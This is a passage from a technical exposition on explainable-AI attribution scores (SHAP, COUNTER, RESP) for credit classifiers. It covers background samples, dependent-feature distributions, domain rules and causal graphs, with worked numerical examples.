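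With more than two values per feature, the score is still linear in the feature's frequencies for a fixed contingency. But RESP takes the maximum over contingencies, so its lowest score may lie inside the box, though its highest is still at a corner. Suppose John's own occupation has a frequency of 0.4 and two others share the remaining 0.6. Under one contingency, changing his occupation to the first of these reverses the decision, and under another, changing it to the second does. The score of John's occupation is then half the larger of the two frequencies. If the first frequency can range from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.2 at both ends but 0.15 in the middle, where both frequencies are 0.3.

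### Samples of background data

Most SHAP software uses a background sample, often of about 100 rows, instead of a product distribution, and a different sample can give different scores. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect by drawing five backgrounds of 100 rows each for the same model and case, then comparing the resulting explanations in pairs.

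Among their four main datasets, the largest differences came from a credit dataset with 45,000 people and ten features. For one type of neural network, two explanations of the same case disagreed on which features were in the top three in 49% of comparisons and on the top feature in 43%. KernelSHAP covered all 1,024 sets of known features here, so the disagreement should come almost entirely from the background. With 1,600 background rows, the top three still differed in 19% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the top feature differed in about 4% and 6% of comparisons with 100 rows. In a separate test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the top three differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, but KernelSHAP could only sample the sets of known features there, so the sampling could also have caused some of the disagreement.

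The scores moved very little, which suggests that many features were nearly tied. But a client who receives only a short list of reasons can't see those near ties. In one German credit case, the model put the risk of default at 94%, and no two of the five explanations agreed on the top three features. The loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case, and KernelSHAP had also sampled the sets of known features, so the background may not explain all the variation.

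Scores can be stable between runs and still differ from those the analyst wanted. The SHAP library can summarize the data by cluster centres, and Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting scores hardly varied between runs. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, however, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 rows. The cluster centres form a different distribution from the training data, so the scores measure something slightly different.

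The same caution applies to backgrounds chosen to resemble the case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reports that such backgrounds reduced the variability of three SHAP methods by about 36% for a medical clinic, with mixed results for a retail store. But the study measured variability across different anomalies, not across repeated explanations of the same one, so lower variability could mean that the method distinguishes less between cases. Choosing similar rows also restores some of the dependence between known and absent features, as the distance weights for conditional SHAP do.

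If the only problem is a small background sample, the bank can use more of its data. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows of a diabetes dataset, the differences between runs disappeared after rounding. A full dataset is still only a sample of the population, but the resulting error is easy to estimate for interventional SHAP because the score is an average over the background rows. If the rows are a random sample, the standard error is the standard deviation of their baseline SHAP scores divided by the square root of the number of rows, so going from 100 rows to 1,600 cuts it to a quarter. The same calculation for the difference between two features' scores shows whether their order is well supported.

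This works for one client and a fixed classifier. Whitehouse and colleagues construct confidence intervals for a harder quantity, a feature's average absolute or squared SHAP score across a population. Their intervals apply when the function being explained must also be estimated.

The classifier may also be uncertain. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* keeps the background distribution fixed and calculates how the scores would change if a few extra cases with unknown labels were added to the leaves of a tree. A leaf where 20 of 60 cases belong to the target class has an output of 1/3, and one more case could move it to 20/61 or 21/61. SHAP scores are jointly linear in the leaf outputs, so for a given allocation of the extra cases, each leaf's worst value can be chosen separately. This makes the intervals efficient to compute, whereas with uncertain marginals the worst value for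 one depends on the others. New cases would change both the leaf outputs and the background frequencies, so an interval that accounts for only one of these may be too narrow.

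## Distributions that keep dependence and cover unseen entities

Bertossi and colleagues regarded both of their distributions as simple first attempts and asked for "realistic, yet tractable" ones. A realistic distribution would keep the link between age and credit history, as the dataset does, and give a new but ordinary client a positive probability, as the product distribution does. Averaging over near matches partly achieves this. Cifuentes and colleagues vary the marginals to compute SHAP intervals, but they keep the features independent. Whether a richer distribution is tractable depends on the score, because COUNTER and SHAP have very different requirements.

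### What each score needs

For a feature F, COUNTER needs to know how likely each value of F is for someone who matches e* on everything else. Any model that assigns a probability to whole entities provides this:

$$P(F = x \mid \text{other features as in } e^*) = \frac{P\big(e^*[F:=x]\big)}{\sum_y P\big(e^*[F:=y]\big)}$$

A feature with ten values requires ten probabilities. They can all be wrong by the same factor, because it cancels in the fraction. This helps with some rich models, such as Markov networks, where the relative probabilities of two entities are easy to compute but the factor that turns them into true probabilities is not. Instead of using a joint model, a bank with 30 features could also train 30 classifiers, each predicting one feature from the others.

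Such a model would correct some of the scores that the product distribution gets wrong. For the Alice who works at the New York office of a Luxembourg bank, it could learn that one in five similar people were born in Luxembourg, even if no past customer matches her exactly. Her birthplace would then score about 0.2 instead of 0.0001. For the 20-year-old, it would give a 30-year credit history a probability close to zero, so the score of 0.2 that came entirely from impossible applications would disappear.

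The blood donor case is harder because, if the number of donations determines the total volume, even a perfect model gives both features a COUNTER of 0. The analyst would then have to merge them into one feature.

SHAP needs the average label given every set of known features, and 30 features have about a billion such sets. The 30 classifiers don't supply these averages, since each predicts one feature from all the others. A joint model supplies them in principle, but there may be too many to add up even if each is quick to compute.

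### Naive Bayes

*Naive Bayes* is one of the simplest distributions with dependent features. One feature, X₀, is linked to all the others, which are independent of each other once X₀ is known:

$$P(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_0) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_0)$$

For example, X₀ = 1 could mean a short credit history, and the other features could include renting a home and being under 30. With binary features, the model has only 2n + 1 numbers to estimate, and it can give every combination of values a positive probability.

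Theorem 8 of *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* states that deciding whether a SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard under naive Bayes, even if the classifier only returns the value of X₀. The difficulty is easy to locate. Let e* have the value 1 everywhere, let p be the probability that X₀ = 1, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities that feature i is 1 when X₀ is 1 and 0. For a set S of other features, Bayes' rule gives

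$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p} \prod_{i \in S} \frac{b_i}{a_i}}$$

Once X₀ is known, the label is certain, so the SHAP score of X₀ is the weighted average of 1 − v(S) over all these sets. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so v(S) is a logistic function of a sum with one term for each known feature. Exact SHAP is also hard for logistic regression on the product distribution because it requires averaging a logistic function over many such sums. The proof of Theorem 8 uses the same problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums.

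COUNTER needs only one of these averages. Suppose p = 1/2 and there are two other features, with bᵢ/aᵢ equal to 1/4 and 1/2. The average label is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.8 with the first feature known, 0.67 with the second known and 0.89 with both known. COUNTER for X₀ is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, while SHAP combines all four averages into a score of 0.29. With 29 other features, COUNTER takes 29 multiplications, while the SHAP formula sums over more than 500 million sets of features.

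The result extends to every class of distributions that includes naive Bayes. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* lists Bayesian networks, Markov networks, factor graphs and decomposable probabilistic circuits. Some of these are popular because single probabilities can be computed from them quickly. A simpler classifier doesn't help, since the result already holds for one that returns a single feature, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. The paper also proves that the problem stays hard when the network has hidden variables and the classifier returns one of the features at the network's edge.

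Like the other hardness results, this one concerns exact scores in the worst case. If the logarithms of bᵢ/aᵢ are all whole multiples of one unit and their total is not too large, a program can compute the score of X₀ by counting how many sets of each size have each possible sum.

Estimating SHAP is easier still, because given any set of known features, we can draw X₀ if it is absent and then draw the other absent features one by one. Each estimated contribution lies between −1 and 1, so the earlier bound on the number of repetitions still applies. A distribution is therefore tractable enough for estimating SHAP if we can draw the absent features given any set of known ones.

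### Fitting the conditional distributions

For numerical features, the multivariate normal distribution meets this requirement. It has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Given known features S, the absent ones are again normally distributed, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(e^*_S - \mu_S)$$

and a covariance matrix that comes from a similar formula. For 23 features, 23 means and 276 variances and covariances are enough to describe the absent features for all 8.4 million sets. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) uses this method alongside the distance weights. It also has a version for features that aren't normally distributed, which transforms each feature to a normal scale, models the links there and then transforms back. A combined method uses distance weights when few features are known and one of the normal models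 when many are. In simulations with known correct scores, these methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP when features were dependent.

A normal distribution covers unseen entities, but it also covers impossible ones. It may fill in a negative debt, and it has no natural way to represent occupations. The *shapr* package therefore offers other methods for mixed data, including decision trees that model the absent features and a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to generate data. During training, the program hides a random set of features in each row and the network learns to fill them in, so one network can handle every set S.

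Since v(S) is only an average label, we can also estimate it without modelling the absent features. We can train a separate regression for each set S to predict the classifier's output from the known features, or train a single regression that also receives a list of which features are known. *Prior-fitted networks* make the first method faster. Pretraining on a huge number of artificial tables lets them predict outcomes for a new table without further training. Changing S requires a new pass through the network instead of a new fit, but the number of sets remains the same.

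*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested these kinds of methods, except prior-fitted networks, on simulated and real data. It recommends a parametric model, such as the normal distribution, if the analyst can specify the form of the distribution almost correctly. Otherwise it recommends generative models, or regressions similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions tend to be slower to train but quicker to produce explanations than methods that draw the absent values.

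On real data nobody knows the correct averages, but a bank can still compare two estimates. Let v be the true average for a set S and v̂ an estimate of it. Over new clients from the same population,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(L - \hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(L - v)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(v - \hat v)^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every method, so the method that predicts the classifier's output better also estimates v better. In the ten-row example, predicting the conditional average given B, which is 0.8 or 0.2, gives a mean squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0.5, as the product distribution does, gives 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the square of 0.3, the distance between 0.5 and the conditional average.

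This test averages over typical clients, so a method can do well overall and still do poorly for an unusual applicant, for whom the dataset has few or no matching rows. The test also measures only how well a method estimates conditional SHAP. A bank that wants to know the effect of replacing a value needs a different quantity.

### Markov chains and tensor trains

Exact conditional SHAP can be feasible if the dependence between features has a suitable structure. In a *Markov chain*, the features have an order, and each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Suppose a client's record consists of 30 monthly payments, each made or missed, and a classifier returns the value for month 15. If month 15 is unknown but some other months are known, the average label depends only on the nearest known month on each side.

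There are 15 possibilities for the nearest known month on the left, including that there is none, and 16 on the right. The more than 500 million sets of other months therefore share only 240 different averages. It is also easy to count the sets of each size that share an average. If the nearest known months are ℓ and r, a set of k months must contain those two and any k − 2 of the months before ℓ or after r:

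$$\binom{(\ell - 1) + (30 - r)}{k-2}$$

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations Under Markovian Distributions* that exact SHAP takes polynomial time for decision trees and some other models under Markovian distributions. In naive Bayes, by contrast, every known feature affects what we learn about X₀, so the sets of known features don't reduce to a few groups. A Markov chain suits payments over time much better than features such as age, occupation, income and debt, which have no natural order.

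A *hidden Markov model* adds an unobserved state that can change from step to step and determines how likely each feature value is. A dataset is a special case in which the hidden state is a row number that never changes and determines every value. Conditional SHAP is #P-hard for datasets, so it must also be #P-hard in general for hidden Markov models. The polynomial-time methods of Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues for hidden Markov models compute interventional and baseline SHAP instead.

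*Tensor trains* give a similar picture. They write the probability of an entity as a product of matrices, one for each feature:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = M_1(x_1)\, M_2(x_2) \cdots M_n(x_n)$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is a number. To average over a feature, we add up its matrices for all its values, which avoids listing every combination. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this structure to compute exact SHAP scores. Naive Bayes with a binary X₀ needs matrices no larger than 2 × 2, so even very small matrices don't make conditional SHAP easy to compute. Computing COUNTER takes only a few such products for any tensor train.

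### Conditioning on a rule

A bank can state some of the dependence between features instead of estimating it from data. Bertossi distinguishes several kinds of *domain knowledge* that it could use. Some rules concern a single entity, such as that nobody under six has a PhD or that anyone without an occupation has no income. Others compare entities, such as a rule that any two clients with the same postcode must have the same city. A third kind is statistical, such as a statement that two features are independent, or a whole Bayesian network. He describes bringing this knowledge into attribution scores as an open challenge.

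Rules about a single entity are the easiest to use. Bertossi's *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) proposes to start with any distribution P and condition it on a rule χ:

$$P_\chi(e) = \begin{cases} P(e)/P(\chi) & \text{if } e \text{ satisfies } \chi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here P(χ) is the probability that a random entity satisfies the rule. Bertossi's example of a rule is that nobody under 20 has an overdraft above $50,000. The method also works for several rules at once, as long as some entity with positive probability satisfies them all. Conditioning the dataset on a rule only deletes the rows that break it, so the proposal is mainly useful for the product distribution, where it removes impossible inputs and keeps unseen ones that satisfy the rule.

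A rule that compares entities doesn't fit this formula directly. But if the bank has a list of postcodes and their cities, it can replace the rule with one prohibition for each wrong pair of postcode and city.

The ten-row table shows how conditioning affects the scores. Its product distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Suppose the bank learns that A = 1 with B = 0 is impossible and treats the one row that has it as a recording error, but leaves the marginals at 0.5. After conditioning, the other three combinations each have a probability of 1/3. The model is still L = A, and the entity is (1,1).

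| Known features | Average label without the rule | Average label with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With the rule, the SHAP scores are

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{7}{12}, \qquad \mathrm{SHAP}(B) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{6} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{12}$$

Without the rule, the SHAP scores of A and B are 1/2 and 0. With the rule, the unused feature B gets a positive score because the features are now dependent, and knowing that B = 1 raises the probability of A = 1 from 1/3 to 1/2. COUNTER stays at 1/2 for A and 0 for B, because both values of A are equally likely when B = 1, and the label is 1 whatever B is when A = 1.

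The bank could remove B's credit by using interventional SHAP on the same distribution, which gives 2/3 to A and 0 to B. But when A = 1 is known, an interventional draw sets B to 0 a third of the time, so the classifier again has to label the combination that the rule forbids. Conditioning avoids that input but gives credit to B, which the classifier doesn't use. A more realistic distribution therefore doesn't settle whether to condition, and it makes the choice matter because the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

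### A rule also changes the marginals

Conditioning on the rule also changes the distribution of each feature. The share of clients with A = 1 falls from half to a third, while the share with B = 1 rises to two thirds. If we delete the faulty row, four of the remaining nine have A = 1 and five have B = 1, so the conditioned distribution no longer matches the data even for single features.

The analyst can correct this by choosing different marginals to start with. If A = 1 has probability 0.8 and B = 1 has probability 0.2, the product distribution gives the three allowed combinations these probabilities:

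| Combination | Product distribution | After conditioning on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.16 | 4/9 |
| (0,1) | 0.04 | 1/9 |
| (0,0) | 0.16 | 4/9 |

The last column is exactly the distribution of the nine rows, because the marginals and one forbidden combination fully determine the distribution of two binary features. With more features, the corrected distribution would match every single-feature frequency and obey the rule, but it would still lack any dependence that the bank hadn't written down. B's SHAP score is 0.18 under the corrected distribution instead of 0.08, so the choice of starting marginals can matter as much as the rule.

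### What rules cost

COUNTER hardly becomes more expensive. Starting from the product distribution, the probability of each value x of F that satisfies the rule is

$$P_\chi(F = x \mid \text{other features as in } e^*) = \frac{p(F = x)}{\sum_{y \text{ allowed}} p(F = y)}$$

where a value is allowed if e* with that value satisfies the rule. The program checks each value, drops the forbidden ones and rescales the frequencies of the rest. It never needs P(χ).

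Exact SHAP can become #P-hard, even for a classifier that returns the value of one feature. The earlier bank formula, (high debt or low income) and (low income or many inquiries), has 5 solutions among the 8 combinations of its three features. We can add a feature X, which is 1 for a short credit history, and impose two rules: everyone with a short history has high debt or low income, and everyone with a short history has low income or many inquiries. All 8 combinations are then allowed when X = 0, but only the 5 solutions are allowed when X = 1.

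If each feature equals 1 with probability 1/2 before conditioning and the classifier returns X, the average label is 5/13. The SHAP scores of the client whose features all equal 1 therefore add up to 8/13, which is enough to recover the 5. The same construction works for any monotone 2CNF formula, so a fast method for computing exact SHAP scores under such rules could also be used to count the solutions of those formulas. The argument applies to interventional SHAP too, since its scores have the same sum. Computing COUNTER for X takes only two rule checks and gives 1/2.

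The construction needs rules that involve many features. If a bank's rules mention only age and credit history, the other features remain independent. A program can go through the allowed pairs of age and history, use the method for the product distribution on the remaining features and combine the results. With ten values each, there are at most 100 pairs, so exact SHAP stays feasible for a decision tree. The same approach works if the bank replaces the rules with the observed joint frequencies of age and history, smoothed so that rare pairs keep a positive probability. 10,000 rows are enough to estimate the joint distribution of two such features well.

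### Restricting the changes instead

*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* describes a second approach, which leaves the distribution alone and restricts the changes that an explanation may make. It writes the search for changed entities as an answer-set program, to which the user can add rules. In an example with a small weather classifier, the program finds that the label of a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind changes if either the humidity becomes high or the weather becomes rainy with strong wind. If the user adds a rule that rain and strong wind never occur together in the region, only the change to high humidity remains.

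Bertossi suggests comparing the two approaches in experiments. For COUNTER on a product distribution, no experiment is necessary if the restricted version rescales the frequencies of the allowed values, because the formula above describes both.

They can differ for RESP, because RESP changes the contingency set first. Suppose A and B must always be equal, so that (1,0) and (0,1) are impossible. On the conditioned distribution, COUNTER for A is 0. With B = 0 as the contingency, e′ is the impossible client (1,0), which the classifier still labels 1. Since A must be 0 when B is 0, redrawing A then gives the possible client (0,0), so the label changes with certainty and A scores 1/2. The weather program applies its rule to every intermediate entity, so with this rule it could not get from (1,1) to (0,0).

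A rule can also make one change trigger another. In Bertossi's example of a moving company, men who weigh more than 100 pounds and are younger than 70 automatically count as able to lift. If a change to an applicant's record makes that description apply, the program can also update the ability to lift. Such a rule could change the values of A and B together, but the score would then belong to the pair.

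The same issue arises when an analyst splits a numerical feature into buckets and gives each bucket its own yes-or-no feature. In the credit data, an external risk estimate of 65 falls only into the bucket from 64 to 71. Moving it to another bucket requires switching one of these features off and another on, and either switch alone produces an impossible record. If five buckets are equally common and we draw their yes-or-no features independently, only 41% of draws put the estimate in exactly one bucket. Treating the estimate as one feature with five values is simpler.

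Restrictions on changes can also express what a particular person could do. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives lowering a person's age and making someone both six years old and married as examples of changes that may not make sense. He treats them alike, but only the second breaks a rule that holds for the whole population. If the bank conditioned its distribution on being at least as old as the applicant, it would remove all younger clients and change the average label that SHAP starts from. Restricting the change instead of the distribution avoids this. Bertossi adds that computing RESP or SHAP with these answer-set programs may require probabilistic extensions, because both scores are averages.

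### Discarding implausible inputs

Rules miss any constraint that nobody thought to write down. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) instead restricts interventional SHAP to inputs that are plausible given the data. The method fills in the absent values without regard to the known ones, then averages only over the plausible results, so changing the classifier's behaviour on implausible inputs doesn't change the scores. The analyst has to decide which inputs count as plausible, and a strict limit may exclude unusual but real clients who are also missing from the dataset.

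The nine rows that remain after deleting (1,0) show how this affects unused features. The model is L = A, and the three combinations in the data count as plausible. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

| Client | Conditional | Interventional | Interventional, plausible inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.38, 0.18 | 0.56, 0 | 0.56, 0 |
| (0,0) | −0.22, −0.22 | −0.44, 0 | −0.22, −0.22 |

For the client (1,1), the restricted method gives B no credit, because both values of A are plausible when B = 1. For the client (0,0), it gives B as much credit as A. When only B = 0 is known, the method discards every draw with A = 1, so B alone determines the label. The restricted method thus credits an unused feature when its value rules out some values of a feature that the model uses, but not when the two features are merely correlated.

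### Causal graphs

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) uses a diagram of which features affect which others. The method sets the known features by intervention, as in Pearl's do-calculus, and lets the features that depend on them change accordingly. Features earlier in the diagram keep their usual distribution. In the paper's bicycle rental example, the season affects the temperature, but changing the temperature would not change the season.

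In the ten-row table, let A again mean a short credit history and B an age under 30. The scores for the client (1,1) depend on the direction of the arrow:

| Assumed cause of the dependence | SHAP(A) | SHAP(B) |
|---|---|---|
| B affects A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A affects B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Something else affects both | 0.50 | 0 |

A young client can't have a long credit history, so the first line is the sensible one here. B's score of 0.15 is then an indirect effect, because age affects history and the classifier uses history. The other two lines agree with interventional SHAP. The data are the same in all three cases, so the bank has to learn the causal direction from another source. Even then, the graph gives the effect of a change in the client's life. For an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses the age column, the score should still be 0.

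COUNTER gives B a score of 0 under every graph because it holds A fixed, which blocks any indirect effect. If the bank wants a RESP-style score for the whole effect of age, it has to let history change with age, much as the moving company's rule updates the ability to lift.

### Unlikely contingencies

A richer distribution also does not fix RESP's weakness of ignoring how improbable its contingency values are. In the version of Alice's case where she needs both a Luxembourg birthplace and no recent inquiries, her inquiries scored 0.15 on the product distribution.

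A distribution that keeps dependence can make this worse. RESP redraws Alice's inquiries given her altered record, in which she was born in Luxembourg. If 60% of otherwise similar people born there have no recent inquiries, the score doubles to 0.3. The model has estimated the 60% correctly, but it applies only to people born in Luxembourg, who make up one in 10,000 customers and do not include Alice.

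Multiplying the score by the probability of the contingency would reduce it to 0.00003. But that would be a different score, because Chockler and Halpern's responsibility depends on how many other features have to change, not on how likely those changes are. A milder option is to allow only contingencies above some minimum probability. A joint model could supply the probabilities, and the bank would have to justify the minimum.
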